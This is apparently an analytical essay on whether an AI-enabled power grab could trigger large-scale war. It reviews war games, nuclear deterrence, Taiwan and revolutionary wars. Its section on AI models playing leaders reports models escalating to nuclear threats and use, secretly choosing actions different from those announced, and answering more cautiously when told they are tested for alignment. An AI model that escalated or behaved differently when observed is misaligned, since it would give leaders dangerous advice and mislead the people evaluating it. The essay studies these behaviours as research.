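In the second game, conventional missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan more important, because each month's output from its chip factories was a larger share of what remained. If that is realistic, a limited attack meant to slow AI down could move the conflict to Taiwan, where the United States and China are most likely to fight.

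Another person involved thought China could have pressed for a deal earlier and more boldly. But the game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act.

### When AI models play the leaders

Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models, which can play hundreds of games cheaply. If the models behaved as people do, this would solve the problem of small samples. The models' own tendencies will also matter if leaders come to rely on AI advisers in a crisis.

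The best direct comparison of human players with language models is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early OpenAI models. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, play a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and had the models simulate teams facing the same choices. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. The models escalated more readily than the experts in the first of the game's two moves. Their simulated players hardly ever disagreed with each other, and describing those players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

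Newer models reason much better about strategy, but they still escalate in war games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced an intended action and then secretly chose its actual one, which could be different. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

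GPT-5.2 played very differently when a game had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline, mostly through restraint, but won six of the eight with one. When it would otherwise have lost on the final turn, it was willing to make extreme nuclear threats or launch large nuclear strikes. This may be relevant to AI, since a state that expects a rival to reach superintelligence by a certain date also faces a deadline. But the games with deadlines had different storylines too, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two.

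In the games about a rising and a declining power, the models' output always included reasons to act before the balance shifted. This is hardly surprising, because the rising power's instructions included a warning that its opportunity might not come again.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got quite different results. Their AI players led two nuclear powers in a border dispute and avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. There were only a few games of each kind, and the players could make any move instead of choosing from Payne's menu, so it isn't clear which difference from Payne's games mattered. If the goal mattered, an AI adviser to a group that had ordered it to secure permanent control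 might be especially dangerous.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models single questions instead of having them play whole games. In crises involving a nuclear-armed state, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. They recommended actual use less than 2% of the time.

Payne's 95% is higher than this partly because it counts whole games, each with many decisions. His games lasted about 15 turns on average, with two players, which makes about 30 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 45% of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the pressure to win and from each side's reactions to the other.

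To test the fear most relevant here, Jensen and colleagues also added a sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger, along with one that raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear threats or nuclear use significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The other five did not change significantly. The models were also inconsistent. When asked each crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases, so a leader who disliked the advice could ask again and might get a different answer.

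Even the more cautious answers may be partly a response to being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was about 21. It fell to 7 when he added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, and every model's score went down. The added sentence also changed the strongest influence on the answers, from the chance of success in 17 of the 20 models to civilian casualties in 12 of them. A government that tested an AI adviser before a crisis might therefore overestimate the adviser's reluctance to go to war.

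Running more games does not remove these problems. League and Dawson point out that every copy of a model has the same biases, so a thousand games with it measure those biases precisely but give little evidence of how anyone else would act. In some of their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people face the same crises, so nobody knows whether human leaders would have done better.

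### Whose decisions are missing?

Most of the human players have been Americans or people who study American policy. Robot Insurgency's 50 players were 17 current or former American officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. There are a few exceptions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members. The Canadian government's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full-day exercise in 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. But the most important unknown is what Chinese leaders would do, and Western players' guesses about that are much weaker evidence than the choices of Chinese officials would be.

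Players also know that nobody will die. League and Dawson think games give players a strong bias towards action. People who have set aside an afternoon for a crisis want to do something about it, while a real president can often wait another day. But a frightened leader might panic when an analyst playing a game would not. These errors could partly cancel out, but we can't tell from the games.

The games may also exaggerate how quickly governments would react. In Two Moonshots, players learn at the start that China is trying to build AGI within a year, and they meet to discuss it. Real officials might spend months arguing about whether to take such a report seriously. If Rendall and colleagues are right that policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, many would not hold such a meeting at all.

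In these games, though, the danger usually comes from a rival state or an AI and rarely from a small group of people at home, which is their biggest gap as evidence about a technological power grab. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND scenario, Viral Uplift, that includes non-state groups, but these are seeking biological weapons. Intelligence Rising has company teams, but they generally end up working with their governments. The AI Futures game about China included a power struggle inside an American AI company, and it became important who physically controlled the computers and wrote the AI's standing instructions. That is much closer to the coups that Forethought describes, but it was one episode in a game about something else.

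A better test would be fairly cheap. The organisers could secretly tell one member of the American team that he controls the country's most powerful AI and wins if he is still in charge at the end. Other teams would play China and the European governments, with only the information that foreign intelligence services might have. A few dozen games would give researchers a much better idea of whether foreigners notice such a plot in time, and whether they blame the plotter or the United States.

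## Would the conflict become a large-scale war?

Several paths could lead from a technological power grab to a war that kills at least a hundred thousand people. Rivals might attack the data centres of the group seizing power and start a cycle of retaliation. Competition for chips might turn the dispute over Taiwan into armed conflict. A nuclear power might use its nuclear weapons early because it feared losing them. Or the takeover might start a civil war that foreign armies joined. On each path, leaders would have several chances to stop the escalation.

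### From a damaged data centre to open war

Suppose China comes to believe a group in the United States is months away from lasting control, and hacks the group's largest data centre. If nobody can prove who did it, the conflict may end there. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet. If American investigators blame China, the president will probably want to hit something comparable, such as a Chinese data centre. But large data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armies, so the damage could spread further than either government intended.

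If the American project recovers, China might conclude that hacking has failed and that only missiles will work. A missile strike on American soil would probably kill people, and the United States would probably attack the base that launched it, at which point the two countries would be at war.

Neither government could be sure that its own weapons worked. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had compromised its forces, and so overestimate its chances. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that the same problem could mildly favour peace, because if both sides suspect that hackers have got into their systems, each will doubt that it can carry out a complicated attack. This effect depends on leaders taking the suspicion seriously.

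Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, because the outcome depends at least as much on how much each side cares about the dispute as on its strength. Size and strength largely decide who wins a conventional war, but a nuclear power that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk of nuclear war. This is why the United States has been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, despite having thousands more warheads.

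Escalation usually favours the side with more at stake, but in a technological seizure of power both sides might have everything at stake. The rival would fear permanent subjection, and the leaders of the group seizing power would expect prison or death if they lost. Neither side would have much reason to stop escalating.

Nuclear powers have recently suffered many conventional attacks without responding with nuclear weapons. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* cites Ukrainian strikes on targets connected with Russia's nuclear forces, Iranian missiles aimed at Israeli nuclear facilities, and the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. These cases suggest that leaders can keep such conflicts below the nuclear level, but also that nuclear weapons do not reliably prevent the first conventional attack. But probably none of these governments thought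 it was about to lose its independence permanently.

### A crisis over Taiwan

Taiwan is probably the most likely place for an AI race to turn into a war between the United States and China, because the two might fight there anyway. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has traditionally left it unclear whether American forces would defend it.

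Many people have hoped that China's need for Taiwanese chips would protect the island. American export controls weaken that protection, because China would lose less if a war destroyed factories whose best chips it can't buy. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was pulling ahead in AI, they might even see an advantage in stopping Taiwan's chip production. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened the controls and has allowed some shipments of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China.

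A crisis might begin with a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The American president would have to choose between letting China decide who gets Taiwan's chips and sending warships through. If the two navies exchanged fire, both would have reasons to hit hard and early. Fearon notes that American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and that AI could improve China's targeting in the first stage of an attack. The United States would want to destroy those missiles before China fired them. But the DF-26, one of the most important, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so Beijing could see an American strike on its launchers as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

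The war would be large even if nobody used nuclear weapons. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, described 24 war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In most of them the invasion failed, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and tens of thousands of people.

Destroying Taiwan's factories would do little to stop a takeover that was only weeks away, because the group would already have its chips. A war over Taiwan therefore seems more likely during a long race, when next year's chips still matter, than in the last days of a power grab.

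### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Both conflicts would become much more dangerous if one side thought it was about to lose its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might make such a loss possible. They distinguish it from a lesser danger, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state subdues its rivals with cyberweapons or drones but leaves their nuclear deterrent intact. Fearon argues that nuclear-armed states could respond effectively to both threats.

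| What AI might attack | How | Possible countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines | Better sensors make the ocean "transparent" | Decoys, or submarines in large lakes such as Baikal |
| Mobile launchers and bombers | Software combines data from many sensors to track them all | More launchers, more decoys, bombers kept in the air |
| Missiles in flight | A nearly perfect missile defence | Missiles that change course unpredictably, nuclear torpedoes, smuggled bombs |
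| Command systems | Hackers block the order to fire | Systems with no network connection, codes printed on paper |

He argues more broadly that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, which requires thousands of uncertain steps to work at the same time against an enemy who is trying to hide. To use invented numbers, suppose a country has 100 submarines, launchers and bombers in total, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. Even with a 99.9% chance against each target, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can destroy many cities.

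However, the chances might not be independent. One successful hack of a command system could stop every weapon at once, which makes hacking especially attractive to an attacker. Fearon thinks the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also expect deterrence to survive. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, they said it depends mainly on second-strike capability. According to a summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, some states have systems designed to retaliate even if an enemy disables their command networks. The summary adds that even if a strike destroyed 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal, the remainder could still do unacceptable damage. China has roughly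 600 warheads, so 5% would be about 30. Patell and Guest cite a forthcoming paper by Coates, which similarly concludes that technical conditions make it unlikely that a state would gain a decisive strategic advantage just by being the only one with powerful AI.

On the other side, Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could make it possible to disarm a rival. The best reason to take this seriously is that if AI did decades of military research in a few years, a rival might not be able to adapt in time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, imagines that the United States had finished an intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could hide its weapons in submarines. In reality,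 technology advanced slowly enough for each side to protect its forces.

Submarines are a good example of the problem because navies build them to last for decades. OpenAI's paper on international security describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, that would amount to a century of progress at today's rate. The science would then be fifty years beyond what anyone now expects by the end of the life of the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, before that submarine had even been deployed.

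But an attacker has to build things too. A new sensor design is useless until factories have made thousands of the sensors and crews or robots have put them in the sea, where the rival may notice. Fearon therefore thinks most of the delay would come from production and organisation, which AI can't skip. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are somewhat less reassuring. According to a summary by Rodriguez, who interviewed them, fast progress could open dangerous "windows of vulnerability" before states have time to adapt.

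Some limits apply even to a superintelligence. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses his line of attack by flipping a coin in private. An AI might be able to use physics to predict how the coin will land, but only with detailed information that it would not have. He concedes that none of his defences would work against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that anyone can determine what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent. They compare people who speculate about it to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

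On this evidence, a lead of a year or two probably wouldn't let a group disarm Russia or China, but a longer lead might if the group had automated factories to exploit it. Small arsenals such as North Korea's would be in danger sooner.

### Why a false belief would be enough

A state can become dangerous merely by thinking that it might lose its second-strike capability. RAND researchers warned in a report, quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), that a system for tracking nuclear launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". They thought a system that almost worked might be even more dangerous than one that already did. *Against racing to AGI* repeats the warning for more advanced AI.

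Suppose a country would lose 100 points if an enemy struck first and nothing if there were peace. If the country strikes first, most of the enemy's weapons survive, and the country loses 95 points to retaliation. Its leader does better to wait unless he is more than 95% sure that an attack is coming. Now suppose he believes that AI can find most of the enemy's weapons, so that the country would lose only 60 points to retaliation. He should then strike if he is more than 60% sure. The enemy can make the same calculation, which gives it a reason to fear him and to strike before he does, whether or not the AI really works.

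Fearon doubts that a leader would launch a first strike out of the blue just because his chances had improved. He worries more about this kind of mutual fear in an intense crisis or the first days of a war. Goldstein and Salib, writing for Lawfare in March 2025, think the temptation is stronger for the state leading in AI, which might attack before anyone else gets AGI. They think the main check on such an attack is its rivals' second-strike capability, so it again matters that both sides believe in that capability.

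A weaker state that fears a disarming strike has less to gain from striking first, since it would face overwhelming retaliation. It would probably try other measures first, such as dispersing its weapons, preparing to fire them at the first warning, or letting machines make part of the decision. Horowitz (2026) expects states to integrate AI in dangerous ways more readily if they have little confidence in their second-strike capability. The Soviet Union set a precedent for automation with its "dead hand" system, which could help launch a retaliatory strike if the leadership was dead.

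These precautions reassure the state that takes them but make an accidental war more likely. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. An automated system with the same data might have treated the attack as real.

Fear has already changed nuclear arsenals without causing a war. Fearon thinks that Russian worries about American missile defence contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop. Russia had these worries even though American defences could not have blocked a full Russian attack. Slow AI progress might affect nuclear forces in a similar way, adding weapons, expense and some danger. If progress were fast, a frightened government would have no time to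 develop a new weapon like Poseidon and might have to choose between trusting its rival and using the weapons it already had.

States would also know very little about what their rivals had achieved. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 when aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive dust. An AI breakthrough leaves no such physical trace. Nuclear diplomacy is also in poor shape. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since then.

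### A takeover that becomes a civil war

A power grab could also cause a large war without any foreign attack on a data centre, if part of the country's army resisted. Walt's *Revolution and War* (1996) argues that revolutions often lead to wars with other countries because they make each side look to the other both more dangerous and easier to beat than it is. Foreign governments fear that the revolution will spread, but they also think that the new regime is weak. The revolutionaries expect a foreign attack, and believe that foreign peoples are ready to rise against their own rulers. Exiles who want help make this worse by telling their hosts that the new regime will collapse easily.

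France fits this account well. In August 1791 Austria and Prussia declared that they would act to restore the king's authority if the other powers joined them. They knew Britain would not, so this was largely a bluff, but many French revolutionaries took it as a real threat. Some also argued that a war would be easy because oppressed peoples would welcome French soldiers. France declared war on Austria in April 1792. The Austrians and Prussians, encouraged by exiled French nobles, expected to march to Paris with little trouble. The fighting lasted, with short breaks, for 23 years.

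Britain, France, the United States, Japan and others sent troops to Russia in 1918, at first mainly to stop Germany from capturing supplies and to get Russia back into the First World War. They then helped the Bolsheviks' opponents, but half-heartedly, because their own people were tired of war. Most of the troops had left by 1920. The intervention convinced the Bolsheviks that foreign powers wanted to destroy them, but it was too small to do so. The civil war killed millions of people, mostly through hunger and disease.

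Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980 is the clearest example of both motives at once. Saddam Hussein feared that Iran's revolution would spread to Iraqi Shias, and he thought that purges had crippled the Iranian army. The war lasted almost eight years.

After a technological power grab, foreign governments might see new rulers who were frightening because of their AI but temporarily weak because some of their own officers were fighting them. Those governments would have a reason to act before the rulers won. The rulers' opponents might even ask a foreign air force to bomb the data centre that ran the rulers' robots. The rulers would then treat everyone who resisted as a foreign agent, and perhaps attack the foreign countries too.

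There are reasons to think the conflict would usually stay smaller than this. Most coups succeed or fail quickly and draw no foreign army. Revolutions spread abroad through ideas, whereas a small group with a powerful AI might have no foreign followers. No government would lightly invade a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and cut him off from the equipment for authorising nuclear launches, foreign leaders watched anxiously but did not intervene. The coup collapsed after three days. Foreign governments would be more likely to send the resistance money, weapons and hackers. They might take greater risks if they could not tell who controlled the country's nuclear weapons.

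One of Forethought's proposed safeguards is for armies to buy their AI from several independent suppliers, so that a plotter cannot capture all of it at once. This should discourage coups, but if someone attempted one anyway, an army's machines might divide more evenly between the sides and fight for longer.

### Why a large war may still be unlikely

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at one end of the debate over preventive war and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the other. Burdette and three co-authors set out their view in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025). AI could strengthen a state enough to tempt it into aggression, or frighten its rivals into attacking first. It could make wars less deadly and less expensive. Leaders might start a foreign war to distract people from the upheaval AI causes at home. Military AI might do something nobody intended,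 or AI advisers might give leaders mistaken or very hawkish advice.

They think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence makes aggression very dangerous, and institutions and human oversight catch many mistakes.

This argument is convincing for ordinary competition in AI and fits the record of the Cold War, but it is less convincing for a power grab. A group that had just taken over a government would probably have dismissed the people who provided oversight, and its leaders might manage crises badly because losing power would ruin them. Deterrence would remain, but only as long as both sides trusted their ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike.

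Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would start a preventive war, partly because policymakers may not take superintelligence seriously. They make an exception for cases where a rival's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly.

Their exception depends on evidence that outsiders can see, so a group that hid its progress well would face a lower risk of war and have a better chance of winning. Obvious progress would provoke more resistance and remove the disbelief that has helped to keep the peace. Efforts to make governments more alert to a power grab could therefore make war somewhat more likely, unless governments also agreed on responses short of war.

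AI might itself help prevent a war. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could monitor arms control agreements and perhaps allow states to make binding commitments. Binding commitments would weaken the main reason for preventive war, though states would have to trust the AI that enforced them.

### How a takeover could end without a large war

The group might win too quickly for anyone to fight. Denmark surrendered to Germany within hours of the invasion on 9 April 1940, because its government saw no chance of holding out. A group that could disable armies and power grids in a single night might get the same response from most of the world. Few people would die fighting, but the takeover would be peaceful only in that sense.

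The attempt might also fail from within. The Soviet plotters of 1991 gave up when they saw that they could not rely on the army and that crowds were defending the Russian parliament. A group that used AI would depend on fewer soldiers, but its members could still quarrel over who should command the AI, and the AI itself might malfunction or refuse orders.

The victims might negotiate instead of fighting. In March 1939 Hitler summoned the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, to Berlin and had Hermann Göring threaten to bomb Prague. Hácha signed away his country's independence that night, and the Czech army did not fight. A nuclear-armed state could get much better terms than Hácha, such as keeping its own government and weapons in return for accepting the group's rule elsewhere. But the group still couldn't credibly commit to the deal, which might last only until it found a way to disarm the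 other state.

### How the chances multiply

A foreign attack would lead to a large war only if a rival government came to believe that somebody was about to gain lasting control, then used sabotage or force, and the conflict escalated that far. The table shows how the chances of these steps combine. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates, and apply only if somebody is attempting a technological power grab.

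| Step | Lower example | Higher example |
|---|---|---|
| A rival believes that the threat is real | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| If so, it uses sabotage or force | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| If so, a large war follows | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **All three** | **6%** | **15%** |

Modest changes in two of the steps multiply the result by two and a half. This helps explain how well-informed people can disagree only moderately about each step but widely about the danger of war.

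Multiplying average guesses can also mislead, because the same circumstances may make several steps more likely. For example, there might be two equally likely worlds, each with a 50% chance of belief. In the calm world, the chance of coercion is 20% and the chance of escalation is 10%. In the frightened world, where an AI is visibly improving itself, those chances are 80% and 50%. Multiplying the chance of belief by the average chances of coercion (50%) and escalation (30%) gives an overall chance of 7.5%. Calculating each world separately and then averaging gives 10.5%.

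The table also leaves out wars that begin in other ways. A civil war or an attack by the group itself could start regardless of what foreign governments believe. Burdette and Demelash's work on defending an AGI monopoly suggests that an attack by the group may be the greater danger. The race could also cause a war over Taiwan before anyone attempted a takeover.

There is less evidence about the last step, escalation, than about the first two. Public statements, intelligence failures and the reactions to AI in 2026 bear on the first, and decades of decisions about whether to attack nuclear programmes bear on the second. But no nuclear power has attacked another's most important strategic project at home in peacetime, let alone one that its leaders thought would decide who ruled the world. Past clashes between nuclear powers stayed limited, which is a reason to estimate a low chance of escalation,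 but the stakes here are a reason to estimate a higher one. If the first two steps each have a 50% chance, the risk of a large war is 2.5% if the chance of escalation is 10%, and 17.5% if it is 70%.
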